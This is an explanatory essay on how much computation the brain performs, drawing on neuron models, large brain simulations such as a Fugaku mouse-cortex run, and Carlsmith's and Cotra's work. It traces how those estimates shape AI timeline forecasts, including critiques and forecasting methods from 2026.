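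### A mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer

For mammals, the largest detailed simulation covers the mouse cortex. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented it at a supercomputing conference in November 2025. According to the paper's title, as cited by the University of Electro-Communications (2025), it has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This works out to about 2,900 synapses per neuron. The model divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the ion flow and voltage in each (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of simulated activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

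These figures give a rough upper limit on the computation the simulation used. Fugaku's peak speed is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so it can do at most 1.6 × 10^19 operations in 32 seconds. Divided among 9 million neurons, that is about 1.8 × 10^9 per neuron for each simulated millisecond, more than 100,000 times what the Branch-ELM neuron uses. The same rate for the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, close to the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for simulating a brain at this level of detail. The actual requirement may be far lower, because programs of this kind rarely come near a machine's peak speed.

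The Fugaku run doesn't test whether a mouse needs this much detail. It simulated only the cortex, which holds about an eighth of a mouse's neurons, at rest and with no body or task. Its wiring can't come from a complete map either, because the largest piece of mouse cortex that researchers have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation, told GeekWire that the run showed technical feasibility and "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." He thought simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain were now within reach, but said that making them realistic would take much more experimental data.

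### Counting operations for whole brains

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed to simulate each animal with a method that Skocik and Long used in 2014. They count the arithmetic operations in one update of a model's equations, then multiply by the number of updates per second and the number of neurons and synapses. The result depends heavily on the length of the time-step. Izhikevich's two-equation neuron takes 10 to 40 FLOPs per simulated millisecond with coarse steps, but can take thousands when the steps are short enough for accurate spike times.

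The method was applied to two models. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses with a fixed pulse shape. The other gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses weaken with repeated use, as in Tsodyks and Markram's model. Both update everything at fixed time-steps, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. By this method, a simulation of a worm's or fly's nervous system would fit on a single modern graphics processor, and a mouse's would need a small cluster. A human brain would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 processors could in theory do more than 10^20 low-precision operations per second.

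Most of that work goes into updating synapses that are receiving no spikes, which Carlsmith left out of his basic calculation. The estimates support that choice. Zanichelli and colleagues find that a program can reduce the total by several orders of magnitude if it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, even if it still updates the neurons at fixed time steps. Most simulation software for graphics processors can't yet do this well.

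For the mouse, the estimates are 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. The whole brain would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one high-end processor can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds. If human neurons needed no more than mouse neurons, 86 billion of them would take 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That range includes the 10^17 that models of single neurons suggest for the human cortex. The 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 processors with 288 gigabytes each, while 3,400 processors running at 10^14 FLOP/s each would be fast enough for the arithmetic.

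Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. Every two years over the past two decades, processors' peak speed has tripled, while the rate at which they can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. The researchers' estimates leave out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses, so neither model could form a new memory. They also exclude the computation needed to fit a model to data, which can be large. A faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five.

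### Computing power or data

Zanichelli and colleagues think the shortage of data is a more basic limit than hardware. Some of them have an interest in the answer, since Arkhipov works on large simulations and Philip Shiu holds shares in Eon Systems, where he now works. But evidence from the worm supports their view. Its wiring was mapped in 1986 and simulating it takes only an ordinary computer, yet the best simulation covers fewer than half of its neurons and one kind of movement.

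Larger brains are harder to measure. As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once with every spike visible. Researchers can often map a brain's structure without recording its activity, but mapping is also expensive. Checking the traced neurons of an entire mouse brain could cost $1 billion or more at 2025 prices, though software that corrects tracing errors is improving quickly. Molecular data, which electron microscopes mostly miss, are even rarer. Researchers could instead learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply the rule to mammals. In 2021, Holler and colleagues showed in slices of mouse cortex that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, which is a step towards such a rule.

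The shortage of data also makes it hard to tell how much detail a simulation needs. To test directly whether dendrites matter in a fly or a worm, researchers could build two models on the same wiring map, one with point neurons and one with compartments, fit both to the same recordings, and compare their predictions for new situations. The compartmental model has many more parameters, so it could fit the first recordings better without describing the animal better. Choosing between the models would require recordings from many situations, ideally including some in which researchers activate several neurons at once.

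## What higher estimates do to AI timeline forecasts

AI forecasters want to know how much computation would match human abilities by any method, not just brain simulation, and when someone will have that much. If neurons are more complicated than neuron-count estimates assume, the forecast date moves later. How much later depends on how fast computing power grows and whether the forecast used an estimate of the brain's computing power.

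### Carlsmith's verdict

In 2020 Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He considered estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

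Carlsmith compares his method to planning a brick bridge over a river that already has a steel one by calculating how many bricks could do the job of the steel. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough for a human-level machine, but he doesn't claim that such a machine must use that much.

Carlsmith gives most weight to adding up the brain's mechanisms, where he allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for computing when each neuron fires. His other methods give conflicting results. Deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up by a factor of 10^3 to 10^6 gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his range is too low, because the computation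 these networks use depends heavily on the size of their input image and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. The 2021 network that copied a cortical neuron did prove larger than necessary, since later networks matched it with about a thousandth of the parameters.

By contrast, an estimate based on the visual cortex starts low. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, which would put the whole brain at only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the region does much more than sort pictures, and the networks of 2020 made mistakes that people don't. If sorting took up a hundredth of the region's capacity, and a network had to be ten times larger to match people at it,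 the estimate would rise to between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody knows the real share of capacity or how much larger the network would need to be. Carlsmith also mentions estimates based on how fast information moves around the brain, but he did not vet any.

Carlsmith knew of the preprint describing a deep-network copy of a neuron, and he lists the 10^21 FLOP/s it implies among the reasons his range could be too low. Among the reasons it could be too high, he lists noise and redundancy among neurons, which may make it unnecessary to model each one, and constraints on evolution, such as the energy supply and the inability to redesign a brain from scratch. He found the reasons for lower figures stronger. He also noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary, which biases this kind of inquiry.

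Newer models of single neurons change Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's total computing power very little. The Branch-ELM neuron uses about seven times as much compute as his upper estimate per neuron, but if only cortical neurons need such a model, the total stays near the top of his range.

### From running a mind to training one

By Carlsmith's figures, hardware fast enough to run a human-level AI already existed in 2020, since the Fugaku supercomputer exceeded the top of his range, but nobody had the software. In machine learning, software comes from training, in which a computer runs a network repeatedly and adjusts its weights each time. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much, to train.

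Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore built her forecast on the cost of training. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, asks when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Cold Takes, the blog of her colleague Holden Karnofsky, defines this as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains that the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress. The date arrives when

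dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress ≥ training FLOP needed with 2020 methods

Every quantity on the left grows over time. Algorithmic progress here means the factor by which better methods have reduced, since 2020, the computation needed for training.

The right-hand side comes from the "anchors", several guesses drawn from biology. The main ones imagine a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain, and estimate its training cost as

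training FLOP ≈ brain's FLOP/s × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

Cotra calls the middle factor the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the network must work on something before it can learn from the result. She put it at about one second for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but it might be hours or years for an AI that has to learn how to master new skills. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and training uses 22 trillion examples (her median), training takes about 7 × 10^29 FLOP at 32 seconds per example and about 7 × 10^32 FLOP at nine hours per example.

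Two other anchors are the computation a brain does over a human lifetime and the more than 10^40 FLOP done by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors and assigned a 10 per cent probability to all of them being much too low.

A training run that needed 10^33 FLOP, for example, would have cost 10^16 dollars, or ten quadrillion, at Cotra's estimated 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed at about the same pace. Together these would cut the cost to a quarter every two and a half years, bringing it to $100 billion around 2041. Her full model, which also had spending rise over time, gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, as Astral Codex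 Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports.

Cotra used the brain's computing power to set the size of the network, and a larger network needs more training examples. A higher estimate therefore raises both the computation per example and the number of examples. She assumed that the number of examples grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. If a thousandfold higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s also means a thousand times as many parameters, training requires about 250 times as many examples and 250,000 times as much computation. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make the increase in computation a millionfold.

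Whether the second multiplication applies depends on what the extra operations do. If they reproduce the physics of dendrites, which experience may not change, the network has nothing more to learn and needs no more examples. The Branch-ELM neuron seems closer to this case, since all cells of one type could perhaps share its hidden layer. So a thousandfold increase in FLOP/s probably raises training compute about a thousandfold, unless the extra complexity also stores things the brain has learned.

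### What changed Cotra's forecast

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She gave a 60 per cent chance by 2050, and her median moved earlier, to about 2040. The largest change was in what she counted as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost any task a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could then build the rest. Such a system could be smaller and could probably learn from short tasks, so she gave more weight to short horizons.

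She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In her model, this has the same effect as overestimating the brain's computing power by that factor. She added that AI would attract more research money and speed up its own development, and that AI systems had passed some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. She did not cite a new estimate of the brain's computing power as a reason for shortening her timelines.

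Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published six years after the report, traces most of the model's error to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the left-hand side of her condition would grow about 3.6-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of only about 1.3. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 show that it grew 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation multiplied by 3.0 from better algorithms. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace than that, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined problems. Later research found something closer to the opposite, with slow progress on easy tasks, where researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, and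 fast progress at the frontier.

An error in a growth rate compounds. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, the gap reaches a factor of a thousand in a little over eight years. Cotra's guess about algorithms, which she said she had researched less than any other part of the model, therefore distorted the forecast within a decade as much as overestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand.

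The retrospective also tested how much the anchors matter. With Epoch AI's growth rates, a version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This doesn't show that a brain estimate a thousand times higher would also have little effect, since it would raise all the main anchors together, with nothing to offset the increase.

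A reader who disputed the retrospective at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Several corrections to the model would each have brought the forecast date forward, and someone who already expected an early date could have reached it by adjusting any of them. The estimate of the brain's computing power can be adjusted in the same way, because Carlsmith's plausible range extends a factor of a hundred on either side of 10^15.

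### What a higher estimate costs in years

If the available computation grows by a constant factor g each year, a requirement that is m times higher delays the date by

years = log m / log g

A thousandfold is almost exactly ten doublings.

| Growth in computation for training | 10 times higher | 1,000 times higher | 1,000,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 19.9 years | 39.9 years |
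| Cotra's 2020 rates for prices and algorithms, with constant spending (1.7-fold a year) | 4.2 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 1.8 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Fivefold a year | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 10.7-fold a year, counting better algorithms | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Forecasters in the days of Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing, and the top row applies to a slow version of that trend. Underestimating a neuron's computing power by a factor of a thousand would have made their forecasts twenty years too early. Since about 2010, companies have also spent much more on each training run, which raised growth to roughly the rates in the lower rows. The same error now shifts a forecast by three to five years. Adding this delay to the corrected date of 2030 gives about 2033.

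The lower rows hold only while spending keeps rising, which can't go on indefinitely, as Cotra noted in the discussion of her update. Spending rises quickly now because it started low, but once a training run costs tens of billions of dollars, further increases become hard unless AI has already paid for them. Suppose the brain estimate rises a thousandfold, and fivefold annual growth in computing lasts long enough to cover the first factor of ten, which takes 1.4 years. If computing then falls back to doubling every two years, the remaining hundredfold takes another 13 years, so the delay is almost 15 years instead of four. A higher brain estimate therefore matters most if the present boom ends soon. If the boom lasts another decade, the forecast date could still arrive within that decade even if the neuron estimate is wrong by a factor of a million.

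At fivefold annual growth, a brain figure of 10^17 FLOP/s, a hundred times Carlsmith's central guess, would delay the forecast date by less than three years, and Dettmers's 10^21, a million times that guess, would delay it by almost nine.

### A lifetime of thinking

The simplest way to compare a brain with a training run is to estimate how much computation the brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by 10^9 gives the total. Cotra's lifetime anchor is based on this calculation.

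Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). The last column of the table shows how long the same computation would take on a cluster that does 10^20 operations per second, about the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus.

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Compared with Grok 4 | Time on the cluster |
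|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^24 | One five-hundredth | 3 hours |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | One fifth | 12 days |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | Twice | 4 months |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times | 300 years |

At Carlsmith's central guess, training runs passed the computation a brain does in a human lifetime before GPT-4, which used twenty times that amount. At 10^17 FLOP/s, they passed it somewhere between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Estimated training compute grew about fourfold a year between those two models. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have been expected about six months after Grok 4, and a company may well have already done one. Only the highest estimates of the brain's computing power imply a lifetime total that training runs have not yet reached. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a run of 10^30 FLOP would come around 2030.

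GPT-4's training used about twenty human lifetimes of computation at 10^15 operations per second, yet the model fell well short of human ability at many tasks. Someone who believes neurons are complicated could conclude that a lifetime must involve more computation than that estimate implies. There are at least two other explanations. Evolution shaped the brain a person is born with, and the lifetime estimate doesn't count that. Models trained with current methods also learn much less from each example than people do. A large language model trains on trillions of words, while a person hears and reads perhaps a billion by adulthood. The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

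The abilities of newer systems bear more directly on the question. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems in 2026 could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and were close to doing some that take a day. If human abilities required 10^30 FLOP of training, it would be odd for systems trained with perhaps a thousandth of that to do so much. It would still be possible, because these tasks are mostly programming, which may be a small part of what a brain can do. Even so, these systems' abilities provide a kind of evidence against the highest estimates that experiments on dendrites can't.

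### Objections to the whole method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and the best-known critic of such forecasts, thinks that correcting the neuron count is beside the point. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imagined conversation in which he argues with versions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. (The real people said only some of the lines he gives them.) He grants that one can plot the growth of computing power, but argues that the date of human-level AI also depends on how fast people learn to build minds and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argues that nobody can plot either of these, and that the brain is a single data point about how much computing power evolution needed, using methods very different from an engineer's.

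Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People find this absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use electricity. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasts based on computation seem reasonable only because people know less about that difference.

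The brain's computing power is a better guide to what AI needs than its energy use is, because computation is more closely tied to the task. Two machines that solve the same problem may need roughly similar amounts of computation even if their power consumption differs a millionfold. But the amounts can also differ greatly, since a sorting program with a bad algorithm can take thousands of times as many steps as one with a good algorithm. The brain's figure is therefore some evidence about how much computation AI needs, but its margin of error should be wider than the disagreement over how much computation a neuron performs.

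Yudkowsky also thinks the direction of the error is predictable. He is confident that a builder who understood minds could match a human with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons can perform at most a few hundred sequential steps per second, and they compensate by working in parallel. A fast processor can imitate parallel steps by doing them one at a time, but slow parallel parts can't in general imitate a long sequence. Similarly, exact hardware can imitate noisy parts more efficiently than noisy parts can imitate exact hardware. He adds that brains use perhaps half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for their computation, so he sees no reason to expect evolution's software to be close to optimal.

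One of Yudkowsky's characters proposes that general intelligence might require simulating the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky replies that copying a particular person might well take that much detail, but that it is absurd to suppose every such detail is useful and no simpler design exists. He is more open to the idea that lasting changes in synapses involve more computation than people think, which he calls the sort of surprise that does happen in reality. His imaginary Moravec answers that such changes are slow and local, and that even a thousandfold error is "just 10 years of Moore's Law". That figure assumes computing power doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, a thousandfold error would take 20 years to make up.

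Supporters of Cotra's method reply that it was never supposed to give an exact date. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. On this reading, the brain estimate gives an amount of computation that is likely to be more than enough, and the date by which someone can afford that amount is a rough outer limit. A higher estimate of neurons' computing power moves that limit later, but it doesn't show that AI will take that long to arrive.

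Another objection is that matching the brain's hardware is not enough without the right software. Allen and Greaves thought that a computer as fast as a brain would be useless until people understood minds. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and he was roughly right about when supercomputers would reach his figure for the brain, but no such AI appeared. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a scene set in 1988. If matching hardware were enough, the supercomputers of that time should have been better at equalling a spider's vision and agility.

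Cotra's answer was to estimate the computation needed for training, since training produces software that nobody knows how to write. This turns part of the software problem into a hardware problem, but only if existing methods produce the required abilities when scaled up. In 2020 she put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, none had, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computation and algorithms. However, Yudkowsky was closer on the date, since he had expected transformative AI sooner than the 2050s.

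Brain estimates are also a poor guide to when AI will gain particular abilities short of human level. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she could infer little from her framework about the next few years, because she had no idea how well a mouse could code if people had bred it for coding over thousands of years. Equal computing power doesn't imply equal ability at a given task. A network with the computing power of a mouse's brain can write working programs, which a mouse can't do.

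### How forecasters work in 2026

Forecasters can now extrapolate from a record of AI systems doing long tasks, which they lacked in 2020. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80 per cent of the time by a stricter standard. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that forecasts she had made about software engineering on 14 January already seemed much too conservative, ten months before she was due to check them.

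Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates from horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If horizons keep doubling every 170 days, systems will do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in about four years, at which point the post predicts that AI will speed up AI research substantially. Four years allows between eight and nine doublings, a factor of nearly 400, which implies a starting horizon of about 25 minutes. The trend is uncertain because growth in computation will probably slow at about the same time, while horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially.

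This forecast depends on the doubling time, as the older ones depended on the growth of computing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would shorten the forecast rise to about two years. Extrapolation has since become harder to check because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The second kind of evidence is how much AI already helps to build AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its forecast of progress in 2026 partly for this reason. AI that is more useful to researchers than expected suggests that automated research is closer, and it also speeds up the research itself. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds commercial evidence, such as Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had grown tenfold each year, and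 compares events with *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of rapid progress. If events keep moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it expects an "automated coder" in 2028, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses similar evidence, including METR's horizons, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities and the growth of the world's AI computing capacity.

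Later forecasts have kept more of Cotra's framework than of her anchors. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places itself in a line of work from Moravec and Kurzweil through Cotra to Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE. Davidson's model and GATE still used the brain to estimate the computation needed to train human-level AI, as Cotra had, and added the effect of AI automating research. The AI Futures Project also counts computation adjusted for better algorithms, but it estimates the amount needed for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Doubling or halving the estimate of a neuron's computing power would therefore not change the project's forecast date for an automated coder.

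Brain estimates still matter to people who think current methods will stall before they reach human level. These people need another way to guess how much computation a human-level system might take, and the brain is the only working example. For them, the difference between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s can still shift a forecast by years or decades, depending on how quickly computing grows after the stall.

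The estimate could also affect forecasts of how fast events move once human-level AI exists, because it suggests how many copies a company could run. If one copy takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a cluster like Colossus could in theory run 100,000 at human speed. At 10^18 it could run 100, and at 10^21 it could not run one, so humans would still do most AI research for some years. Forecasters have less and less reason to estimate the number of copies from neurons, since they can measure how much computation existing AI systems use when they do a researcher's work.
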